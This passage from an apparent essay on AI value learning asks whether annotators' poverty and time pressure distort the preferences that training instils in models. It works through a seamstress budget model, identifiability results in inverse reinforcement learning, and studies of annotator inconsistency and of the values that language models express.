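The model describes choices in which people give something up, such as which shirts to sew or what to buy. Rating a chatbot's answers mostly doesn't involve such a tradeoff, because an annotator who prefers the instructions for a French seam loses no income by saying so. The results therefore apply most directly to AI systems that learn from people's purchases, work or use of time.

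### The seamstress's budget

Suppose the seamstress could earn an income m by sewing only plain shirts. She gives up an amount c of that income by working more carefully and spends the rest, x, on necessities, so x + c = m. Her satisfaction is

U = ln(x − 10) + b × ln(c + 5)

The logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of income or care adds less than the one before. She needs more than 10 to live on. The learner tries to infer b, a number that is zero or more and measures how much she values careful work. She can't choose a negative c, because a plain shirt already has the least care her employer will accept. All the figures are invented.

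When c is 0, giving up a little income costs her satisfaction at a rate of 1/(m − 10), while the extra care adds satisfaction at a rate of b/5. She does some careful work only if the gain is larger than the cost:

b/5 > 1/(m − 10), or equivalently m > 10 + 5/b

If her income is above that level, she gives up more of it until the two rates are equal, which happens at

c = [b(m − 10) − 5] / (1 + b)

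| How much she values care (b) | Income above which she does any | c when m = 18 | c when m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 0.6 | 10 |

At an income of 18, workers with b of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 behave the same way, so a learner who sees c = 0 can conclude only that b is at most 0.625. The worker with b = 0.75 does a little careful work even at this income, much like the people Maslow described who create despite deprivation. At an income of 40, the workers' choices differ. A learner who sees c = 2 can work out that b is exactly 0.25, because b = (c + 5)/(m − c − 10).

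A learner that knows the budget is therefore uncertain about b when the person is poor, but not wrong about it. A learner that gets the budget wrong can also get b wrong. If it believed the seamstress had 40 when she had only 18, it would infer from c = 0 that b is at most 0.17, and would rule out both 0.25 and 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which options people had can sometimes be catastrophic for inferring what they want.

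Premise 4 is true of methods that leave out the budget, such as the Bradley-Terry model. But a developer who knows people's budgets can add a budget term to the model.

### What hides the value

Poor workers in this model do no careful work because the 5 in the formula makes it possible to do entirely without extra care. If the formula had ln(c) instead of ln(c + 5), satisfaction would fall without limit as c approached zero, and anyone with b above zero would do some careful work however poor she was. At an income of 18, the worker with b = 0.25 would give up 1.6 and the worker with b = 0.5 would give up 2.7, so the learner could tell them apart.

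A tight budget may hide some values more than others. Poor people who fast for religious reasons go without food they could have eaten, so their choices show their commitment despite their poverty. Craftsmanship is easier to miss, since a seamstress who cares about it can sew plain shirts for years without adding a stitch that her employer doesn't require.

The floor under c also hides b. Suppose her employer paid extra for even rougher shirts, which would let c fall below zero. At an income of 18, the worker with b = 0.5 would choose about −0.7, the worker with b = 0.25 would choose −2.4, and the worker with b = 0 would make her shirts as rough as the model allows. Their choices would then differ, although none of them started with more money. A learner might therefore find out more about poor workers' values from the extra earnings they turn down than from what they spend on quality.

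Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result about limits that hide what someone wants. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly chooses, somewhat randomly, between two actions and values the second 2 points more than the first. Without a limit, this person would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a rule caps it at 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the rule would infer a gap of 1.1 points and expect the person to stay at 75% after the rule was lifted. An observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1 points.

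Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had in mind safety rules for machines such as self-driving cars, but the cap has the same effect as the floor under c. An observer who ignores the cap gets a precise answer that fits all the data but fails once the cap is removed. Anyone who wants to know what poor people would choose if they were secure needs an answer that still holds without the limit.

### When people choose inconsistently

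Real people don't always pick what they like best. Learners usually allow for this by assuming that the chance of choosing an option rises with its advantage, according to the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a worker with an income of 18 chooses between c = 1 and c = 0. The advantage of c = 1 is

ln(7/8) + b × ln(6/5) = −0.134 + 0.182b

A worker with b = 0 then picks the careful option about 46.7% of the time, and a worker with b = 0.5 picks it about 48.9% of the time. This inconsistency gives a learner a little information, because even a poor worker sometimes picks the careful option, and does so slightly more often if she values care.

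But the difference is so small that a researcher would need roughly 7,600 choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Both groups also choose the careless option more than half the time, so a system that inferred each group's values from its majority choice would never learn that one group values care.

More income barely helps a learner tell the two workers apart from this choice. At an income of 40, they pick the careful option 49.2% and 51.4% of the time, and telling them apart takes about as many choices as before, because the value adds b × ln(6/5) to the advantage whatever the income. A larger difference between the options helps much more. If the options are c = 7 and c = 0, about 700 choices per group are enough at an income of 18, and about 330 at an income of 40. The most useful data would come from people who face large trade-offs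 and can afford either option.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the learner knows how inconsistent people are. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a scale for this inconsistency, which divides the advantage before it goes into the curve. When the scale is near zero, people nearly always choose what they like best, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. The calculations above set the scale to 1. If it were about 3.15 for workers with b = 0, they would pick c = 1 over c = 0 about 48.9% of the time, the same rate as workers with b = 0.5 and a scale of 1.

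So 7,600 choices per group could show that two groups differ, but not whether one cares more about good work or just chooses more haphazardly. People who are tired or rushed may well choose more haphazardly, which would make time pressure look like a difference in values. Offering the bigger choice as well would help distinguish the two explanations, because at an income of 18, the haphazard workers would pick c = 7 over c = 0 about 34% of the time, compared with 16% for the workers who value care. But that works only if people's inconsistency follows the same curve in both choices.

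### One record of choices, three readings

Suppose the learner watches a seamstress choose c = 0 at an income of 18 and, years later, c = 6.7 at an income of 40. On the hidden-value reading, b was 0.5 both times. On the changed-weight reading, b might have risen from 0.2 to 0.5, and on the new-value reading it rose from 0 to 0.5. All three readings are consistent with the same choices, because her spending on care rises with income even when b stays fixed.

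The readings do differ in how she would have answered a hypothetical question at the start. If someone had asked her, at an income of 18, what she would do with 40, her answer would have depended on her b at the time:

| Reading | b at the time | What she says she would choose with 40 | What she later chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Changed weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
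| New value | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

Her answer matches her later choice only if she already held the value but it was hidden. If the weight she gives the value changed, an honest answer is too low by a factor of eight, and if the value is new, an honest answer gives no sign of it.

The table assumes the seamstress can predict her own choices. Maslow's hungry man could not, since he expected to want nothing but food for the rest of his life. If she says 0.8, she might have a b of 0.2, or a b of 0.5 and be bad at imagining comfort. She might also exaggerate her love of good work to please the person asking, since she loses nothing by giving a hypothetical answer.

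A developer could instead watch richer people, whose choices are real but show what rich people value now. Inferring a poor person's values from those choices means assuming that rich and poor people have the same b, which conflicts with premises 1 and 2.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

The general version of this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's goals from their actions. It represents what the person wants as a reward, a number for each action they might take in each situation.

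Watching someone in one environment is usually not enough to learn what they value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many different rewards would lead to the same behaviour, even if the learner knew exactly how the person acts in every situation in that environment. The learner has trouble separating what people enjoy now from what they expect to gain later. A seamstress may finish her seams neatly because she likes doing it, which is craftsmanship as premise 2 defines it, or because she hopes a good reputation will bring better-paid orders next year, which is not.

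Cao and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the reward, up to an added constant that makes no difference to behaviour, if it sees the person act in two sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of concern for the future. The seamstress's last week before retirement would roughly approximate a change in her concern for the future, because a good reputation would no longer bring her much. If she still finished her seams neatly, she probably liked doing it.

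*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) went further and let the learner choose the environments. A learner that can choose freely needs only a few environments to learn everything about the reward that behaviour could reveal. In the budget model, one well-chosen income is enough for anyone whose b is above zero, because the model has only one unknown number and a high enough income will reveal it.

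These results support watching the same people under different budgets, but they depend on the reward staying the same in every environment, which is true on the hidden-value reading and false on the other two. If security changes what the seamstress wants, a learner that watches her both poor and rich gets one observation of each of two different rewards.

Economists already predict choices under conditions that nobody has yet experienced. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers inferred what Danish drivers wanted from their choices under the high tax, then calculated how drivers would behave if the government cut it and raised the tax on petrol. They concluded that most people would be better off and that cars would emit less carbon dioxide.

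A developer predicting what poor people would choose if they were secure would be doing something similar. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumptions used to pin down estimates are mistaken, the estimates can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions once conditions change. It also seems safer to assume that a tax cut wouldn't change what Danes want from a car than that ten years of comfort wouldn't change what a seamstress wants from her work.

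People don't always act in their own interests, so a learner has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without assumptions about how well people pursue what they want, any behaviour is compatible with any reward. A woman who sews plain shirts all day might love plain shirts, or she might love fine ones and be hopeless at getting what she wants. Seeing her in more environments would not necessarily show which is true.

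Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another, about as simple as the sensible explanation, is that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and reliably picks the worst option. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about human rationality that it can't get from watching behaviour.

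Nobody seriously believes the absurd explanations, and people agree about each other's motives well enough for everyday purposes. It is harder to choose between explanations when they are all plausible, as with Inglehart's miser, who kept accumulating money long after he had enough. Perhaps he valued money more than anything it could buy, or perhaps he had never lost the habits of a poor childhood and would have been glad of help stopping. His bank statements would look the same either way, and an AI system that managed his savings would have to choose between these explanations.

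A learner can at least detect what its data leaves undetermined. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies robots that learn a task from people's demonstrations. When the demonstrations contain no information about some feature of the task, any weight on that feature fits them equally well. The paper's method looks for such features, explains in words what the robot has inferred so far, and asks for demonstrations aimed at the gaps. In the budget model, a similar learner would report that b is between 0 and 0.625 instead of settling on 0.

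### Which explanation language models prefer

When the data fit several explanations, a system's tendencies determine which one it acts on. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested these tendencies in nine language models. They showed each model a series of choices by an imaginary user in which a value always coincided with a surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. They then swapped the features and asked whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

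On average, the models followed the value in only 30% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 40%. Showing the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

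The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so the models' answers show which explanation they favored, not a logical mistake. In 91% of cases, people who had been told which value a user held expected the user's choice to follow it, but their task was much easier than that of the models, which had to infer the value from examples. The models also did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values were involved, so they probably struggled mainly to identify the value.

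Scarcity can make a value and a surface feature coincide in much the same way. If poor customers always buy cheap, plain shirts, their purchases could reflect a liking for plainness or a need to save money. A shopping assistant that inferred a liking for plainness would keep recommending plain shirts after the customers became rich. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test a case like this, and they gave the models examples in a prompt instead of training on them, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The nine models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also far behind the best models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones.

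In a related study, *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model rated people on 19 values after reading their casual conversations with a chatbot. Its ratings exactly matched people's own survey answers 30% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time. The model was at a disadvantage with values that had never come up in conversation, just as a learner is when it observes the seamstress only at an income of 18.

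*PairPref* (2026) tested whether eight models would set aside a known preference when it didn't fit the situation. In one case, a user who accepts only hand-poured, single-origin coffee wants advice on ordering at a market stall, but limited resources rule that coffee out. One model's answer began "Skip the urn" and sent the user to another shop. When the models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference both where it fitted and where it didn't in 71% to 92% of the paired situations. A learner that ignores budgets can mistake a lack of money for a lack of interest. These models made the reverse mistake, answering as if a user with an interest also had the means to pursue it.

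## What preference data contains and which values trained models express

Premise 3 is that preference data comes from people under scarcity. That depends on who compares the responses, what developers ask them to judge, and how much time they have. The trained models are also evidence, because if scarcity had strongly shaped the judgments used to train them, we would expect their responses to emphasize economic and physical security.

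### Who compares the responses

Early preference data came from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 115 annotators made the 169,352 comparisons in a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, and that 28 of them made most of those. Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert. A developer typically hires a data company, which recruits the annotators, and the two firms agree on detailed instructions. A small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. Developers who need data on mathematics or coding have to book it weeks in advance.

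Ordinary users supply feedback too. ChatGPT has shown people two responses and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies may train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models. AI models also judge responses, as GPT-4 did for the public dataset UltraFeedback. Some data needs no human or AI judge, because software can check which of two answers to a sum is correct.

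Commercial data is mostly private, so the best-documented comparisons come from datasets that researchers can download.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data (2022) | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The data company paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Even the lowest rate is well above the starting pay that GlobalLogic's raters reported. But a good hourly rate doesn't make annotators financially secure if the work soon runs out, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons, which is probably no more than a few days' work.

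These annotators were also unlikely to be typical of their countries. They all needed some English to follow the instructions, and people who do this kind of work tend to be better educated than the public. Education was the hardest trait to balance, which matters because schooling may shape people's values whether or not they are secure.

Premise 3, as a claim about annotators' own poverty, is true of only some annotators. It may well describe a general rater with unpaid gaps between jobs, but probably not a specialist whose time developers must book weeks ahead. It applies to users only to the extent that they are poor.

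Premise 3 is true almost by definition in a society where nearly everyone must work to live. The specialist and the rater both live in such a society, and so did most of the people who wrote the text that AI judges learned from. The data therefore includes hardly anyone who grew up without needing to earn a living, so it can't show what difference that need makes.

### Judging on whose behalf

Poverty could affect an annotator's judgment even though she spends nothing by preferring a thoughtful response. In one of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the user asks what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. An annotator who is short of money may prefer the response with the cheapest suggestions because she imagines herself paying. She would be judging what is sensible on her budget, but a reward model trained without information about her budget would learn that cheap suggestions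 are better for everyone.

An annotator's instructions might tell her to ignore her own tastes. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely say what role annotators' judgments are supposed to play, and distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. Designers can overrule the annotators and test them against their own answers. The GlobalLogic worker who was told to choose whichever response best fitted the guidelines seems to have had this role. If annotators do it well, it is the guideline writers' material security that matters, and few people who design AI systems at large companies are poor.

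When annotators' judgments serve as evidence, they give designers a reason to believe something. To find out whether a seam will hold, designers need a good tailor, rich or poor. But if they want to know what a community wants, they need a cross-section of it, and data from only poor or only rich annotators would be misleading.

In the authority role, annotators act like a small legislature. Their decisions bind the designers because the annotators represent the public and the designers have agreed to accept even decisions they think are mistaken. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative sample. If designers threw out poor people's judgments because scarcity had influenced them, the annotators would no longer represent the public, and their decisions would no longer be binding.

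Annotators for Community Alignment were instructed to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, which rules out treating their choices as an extension of the company's judgment. Many commercial projects instead have annotators apply external criteria, so the same choice can reflect what an annotator wants in one dataset and what she thinks a guideline requires in another. Under Premise 3, both count as evidence of annotators' values.

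### Picks without a preference behind them

Some choices in preference data may not express anyone's preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this also happens in RLHF, especially with questions about values.

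A search of PRISM found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts and responses that the same annotator had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of those pairs. One annotator gave a model's simple greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and response were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these and had made one up on the spot in 14. They attributed four to failures such as misreading the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These figures describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most annotations fail to reflect a real preference.

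In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to much the same request in different words. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

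Part of that pattern could be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators who pass the filter may therefore simply be the strictest. Still, the result shows that the verdicts in a dataset can depend heavily on whose answers a developer counts. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models.

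Random picks make a value look weaker than it is. In the cotton dress example, 73 of 100 annotators picked the faster seam, which gave a gap of about 1 between the scores. Suppose 50 of the 100 had no view and split evenly, 25 to each response. Then 48 of the other 50 picked the faster seam, which corresponds to a gap of 3.2. If most people with a view preferred French seams instead, random picks would likewise make their preference appear less than a third as strong as it is.

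A developer could better distinguish the three readings of how values gain weight by asking an annotator the same question twice. If her love of fine work is hidden, she should pick the French seam fairly reliably each time, since she gives up nothing by picking it. If she would come to love fine work only by living in security, she may have no view about seams today, and her picks could change from week to week. A steady preference for the faster seam, though, would fit more than one reading.

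Time pressure seems the kind of scarcity most likely to produce such picks. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that it encourages snap judgments, but they compared repeated and reworded items, not rushed and unhurried annotators. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. This is weak evidence against the idea that poverty makes people much more erratic, because a large effect would probably have shown up as a demographic difference.

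Premise 3 is plausible for haste, given the raters' accounts of shrinking time limits. But haste seems likely to make the data noisier and more influenced by surface features. None of these studies showed that rushed people come to value security more, as Maslow and Inglehart thought insecure people do.

### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with models' behaviour along the two main axes of the World Values Survey. One runs from survival to self-expression values. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight.

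The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for help with stage fright or for a funny wedding toast. For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote several short responses expressing different values. The researchers kept one response for each end of an axis and one that balanced the two. They added the model's ordinary response as a fourth, which they called the default. About 70% of the prompts tested one of the two survey axes, and the rest tested views on gender roles or on individuals and groups.

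The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, matching each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite response to each. On the survival axis, a self-expression response counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a survival one as 0, and a person's score was the average of their picks. The other axis worked the same way.

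The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, the newest from early 2025, and collected 20 responses per prompt from each. GPT-4o judged whether each response was closer to one end of the axis than the balanced response that people had seen. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

People's scores clustered around the middle of both axes but spread widely, with many people in each of the four corners. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on each axis. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-minded than every model, or both.

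The models showed the same tendency in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to an essay about Wikipedia praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but stressed free access and saving time in Hindi.

The 41% figure excludes every case in which someone picked the default response. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, French people 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, and Zhang and colleagues excluded it because two responses would otherwise often have expressed those values. Including the default shifted people's scores towards self-expression, although a substantial minority in every country remained on the survival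 side.

So many people may be happier with the models than 41% suggests. They may have liked the default's values, or just found it clearer than responses written to illustrate a point of view. It may have been less popular in India because it suited Indian values less well, or because it read less well in Hindi, which half the Indian participants used.

The comparison between countries matters at least as much for premise 3. Inglehart found wide gaps between rich and poor countries, but when people in these five countries compared chatbot responses, the spread of scores was similar in India and the United States. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday prompts explain this, since few people's views on abortion or national pride affect which holiday tips they like. A polling company's sample may also miss India's poorest people. But if living in a poorer country barely changes how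 people judge ordinary responses, scarcity among annotators may affect ordinary preference data less than premise 3 requires.

### Responses that nobody gets to pick

Preference data can't show that annotators want something if every response they compare lacks it. If both responses to a question about sewing a cotton dress had explained only the fastest method, the choices of 100 annotators who loved French seams could not have shown that preference.

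Developers usually obtain candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average across models, sets of four such responses included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. If every prompt were alike, about 4% of single responses would be traditional and about 8.5% would lean towards survival. More randomness did not reliably help, because a model can word the same view in many ways.

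To get more varied responses, they asked one model for all four at once, so that it could avoid repeating itself, and instructed it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

The researchers also tested whether this helps models learn. They made three versions of the data from the prompts in PRISM. In the first, a single model wrote each candidate response independently. The second kept PRISM's original candidates, which came from an older set of 21 models. In the third, a single model wrote deliberately diverse candidates. An AI judge then always picked the response closest to a chosen value, as a perfectly consistent annotator would, so any failure to learn the value would come mainly from the candidates.

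The table shows how often the same judge found that Llama 3.1 8B expressed the chosen value more strongly after being trained directly on the preference data than before. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
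| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Diverse candidates from one model worked better than ordinary candidates from 21 models. But they did not help when the researchers put ten examples in the model's prompt instead of training it. The model still did not express survival values more strongly.

This problem for value learning is unrelated to annotators' poverty. Even rich, unhurried craftspeople could not teach a model to care about workmanship if none of the candidate responses mentioned it. The constraint is on the list of responses, rather than on people as in Premise 4, so a developer could loosen it without finding new annotators.

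Asking for diverse values may not be enough to bring up craftsmanship, though. A model asked for four different views on a wedding toast might offer a religious one and a feminist one, because people argue about religion and gender. People rarely argue about details of craft such as French seams, so the model may overlook them. A developer who wanted to learn about craftsmanship would probably have to ask for it explicitly or invite craftspeople to write some of the candidate responses.

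### The opposite of the predicted lean

The 21 models lean away from survival values. On the one axis that links security with values across whole societies, they resemble rich countries more than poor ones. If preference data carried the effects of scarcity into trained models, we would expect them to lean towards survival values.

That is a real difficulty for the argument, but there are several ways in which it could be less serious than it looks.

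The models may have picked up their lean from the text they were first trained on, or from guidelines written by well-paid staff, rather than from annotators. In that case, the lean would show that these other influences outweigh any effect of scarcity on annotators' judgments, not that annotators are materially secure. Premise 3 would still add little to the argument.

The measurement may also partly reflect politeness. The judge's instructions linked survival values with an ethnocentric outlook and with low trust and tolerance. Few companies want a chatbot that sounds suspicious of foreigners. A model could avoid that tone and still constantly recommend the cheapest and quickest option.

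Most importantly, self-expression is not the same as craftsmanship, restraint or meaning. The judge's description of self-expression covered environmental protection, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, gender equality and a say in decisions. Of these, only environmental protection is close to restraint. A model can support all of them and still disregard craftsmanship, for example by always recommending the seam that is quickest to sew.

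Craftsmanship could count as a survival value, since a response that recommends a French seam because the dress will last for years is partly about saving money. Wanting children to work hard also correlated with survival values in Inglehart's data. Restraint may be partly a traditional value, since many people practise it through religious fasting or learn thrift from their parents.

Meaning has the clearest link to tradition. Oishi and Diener found that people in poorer nations had a greater sense of meaning in life, and religion helped explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about giving themselves time. If a model rarely offers the religious reply, annotators rarely get the chance to reward it, and the model will keep giving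 everyone secular replies.

This suggests that models may give too little weight to meaning because they neglect the values of traditional people, many of whom are poor, and not because poor people's judgments have crowded it out, which was the original worry. If so, a developer who gave more weight to materially secure people would make the problem worse. The evidence is indirect because the study did not measure meaning separately, and traditional values include deference to authority and national pride as well as faith.

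### Newer models and shaky measurements

Later studies mostly find a similar lean in newer models, but they also show how hard it is to measure. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 224 short scenarios based on versions of the same two axes. Each scenario ended with two reasonable courses of action. The models' scores were the share of scenarios in which they chose the more secular option or the more "emancipative" one, which favoured values such as autonomy and equality over obedience.

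The scores depended a good deal on the model's task. Models chose these options 80% of the time on average when they judged someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when they acted on a user's behalf. The share was 76% for scenarios about family and 58% for those about work. On the secular axis, the scores of A-vibe, a Russian model, differed by half the scale between two roles.

The models' ranking was more stable than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and translating the scenarios into Russian did not change the ranking much. Many models in the middle of the ranking still moved a long way.

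These scores can't be used to compare models with people, because no people took the test. The lean toward secular or emancipative options is also uncertain. That option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios where the researchers could identify it by its wording, and the second option was slightly longer on average. A model that tended to choose the second option would have looked emancipative regardless of the options' content. An earlier pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers did not keep enough detail about it to rule out a small one.

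Ordinary questionnaires have a worse problem, because models tend to contradict themselves when answering them. Didenko and colleagues describe work by Meyer and others, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am careful with money" and "I spend freely". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but the models tended to agree with both or disagree with both. Habits of answering, such as agreeing regardless of what a statement says, explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

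Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, say that any such test must be reliable, meaning it gives stable results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to. They add that a word like "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. A model could reliably favour self-expression on a questionnaire, but its answers might not predict how it will advise someone about a job.

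In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 models on ten values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and compared them with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The best-known models had similar scores, mostly outside the range of human answers. Most of them came closest to a type of respondent who scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction, a type that made up 10.5% of the survey sample.

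The study's closest measure to restraint is hedonism, the value people place on pleasure. Seven of the 12 leading commercial models in the study's main table had hedonism among their top three values, and none had tradition. That would fit a lack of restraint, although someone can value pleasure highly and own very little.

However, the table is hard to trust on this point. The researchers describe the most common human type as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists its top three values as power, universalism and conformity. The study also relied on survey-style rating scales, and Meyer and others found that models' answering habits matter most on such scales.

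Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested models in imagined situations with varying pressure, including economic hardship. Social norms and hierarchy changed the models' answers more than hardship did. Under strong pressure, models tended to give less weight to achievement, pleasure and excitement, while the weight they gave to concern for other people barely changed. Models may have learned from text how people under pressure talk, so their answers can depend on the circumstances a prompt describes, regardless of the annotators' own circumstances.

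### Advice close to the three values

The advice models give is a better guide to how they affect people than their answers to questionnaires, and some of it touches on craftsmanship and meaning. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with ten personal dilemmas on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 responses on a scale from 1 (puts the group first) to 5 (puts the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then converted each country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question to the same scale and subtracted it from the scores.

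On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist. The comparison is uncertain because a 3 for advice about an arranged marriage may not mean the same as a 3 on a question about divorce. The two judges' scores also correlated only moderately, at 0.575.

The dilemma closest to craftsmanship is about an employee who knows a better solution than the manager's. Sennett's conscientious laboratory technician might well want to speak up. The three models tended to advise caution and deference, and this was the only dilemma on which their advice was clearly less individualist than the survey answers. This result fits the lower scores for work that Didenko and colleagues found. The advice may still be wise for someone who can't afford to lose the job, and employees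 challenge managers for many reasons besides caring about the work.

A dilemma between religion and a career is the closest to being about meaning in life. Its average gap was almost zero, while the gaps in the marriage dilemmas were well over a point, so there is no sign that the models push people away from religion as strongly as they push them towards independence in marriage. But an average can hide opposite errors in different countries, and a religious duty may not be what gives someone's life meaning.

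None of these studies set out to measure craftsmanship, restraint or meaning, so their results only hint at how models treat those values. A direct test could use the same two-option format. For craftsmanship, a scenario might describe a lining that no customer will ever open, then offer a quick finish and a careful one, stating how much longer the careful one takes. To avoid the format's known faults, the researchers would swap the order of the options, keep them equally long and repeat each scenario in different words.

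Researchers would also need to give the scenarios to people, some of whom had been materially secure for years and some of whom had not. The argument predicts that secure people would choose the careful finish more often than insecure people with similar schooling and experience of the work, and that models' choices would be closer to those of the insecure group. If the two groups chose alike, a model that always preferred the quick finish would still be missing something, but annotators' material insecurity would be unlikely to be the reason.

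## Whether values formed in security have more authority

Suppose such a test showed that secure people chose the careful finish more often than insecure people with similar schooling and experience. Premise 5, that AI systems should serve security-dependent values, would still need its own argument. Values change for many reasons, and later values aren't always better. Swedes who won large lottery prizes became more opposed to taxes on wealth, but they also had more to lose from those taxes, so few people would conclude that winning had taught them something about taxation.

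A defender of premise 5 might mean that values formed in security are a better guide to what is worth having, or that they are more truly the person's own. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a collector's daughter may have excellent taste in furniture that she copied from her father. Four existing arguments might support one claim or the other, though most are not about AI.

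### Judges who have tried both

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that some kinds of pleasure are better than others in quality, not just in amount.

1. When all or almost all the people who have experienced two pleasures clearly prefer one of them, and not out of a sense of duty, that one is more desirable.
2. People who know both kinds equally well, and can enjoy both equally, clearly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination.
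3. That life is therefore more desirable, even if it brings more discontent.

A fool may disagree, but according to Mill the fool knows only one side of the question. Similarly, only a seamstress who has sewn both plain shirts in a hurry and fine work can say how the two compare.

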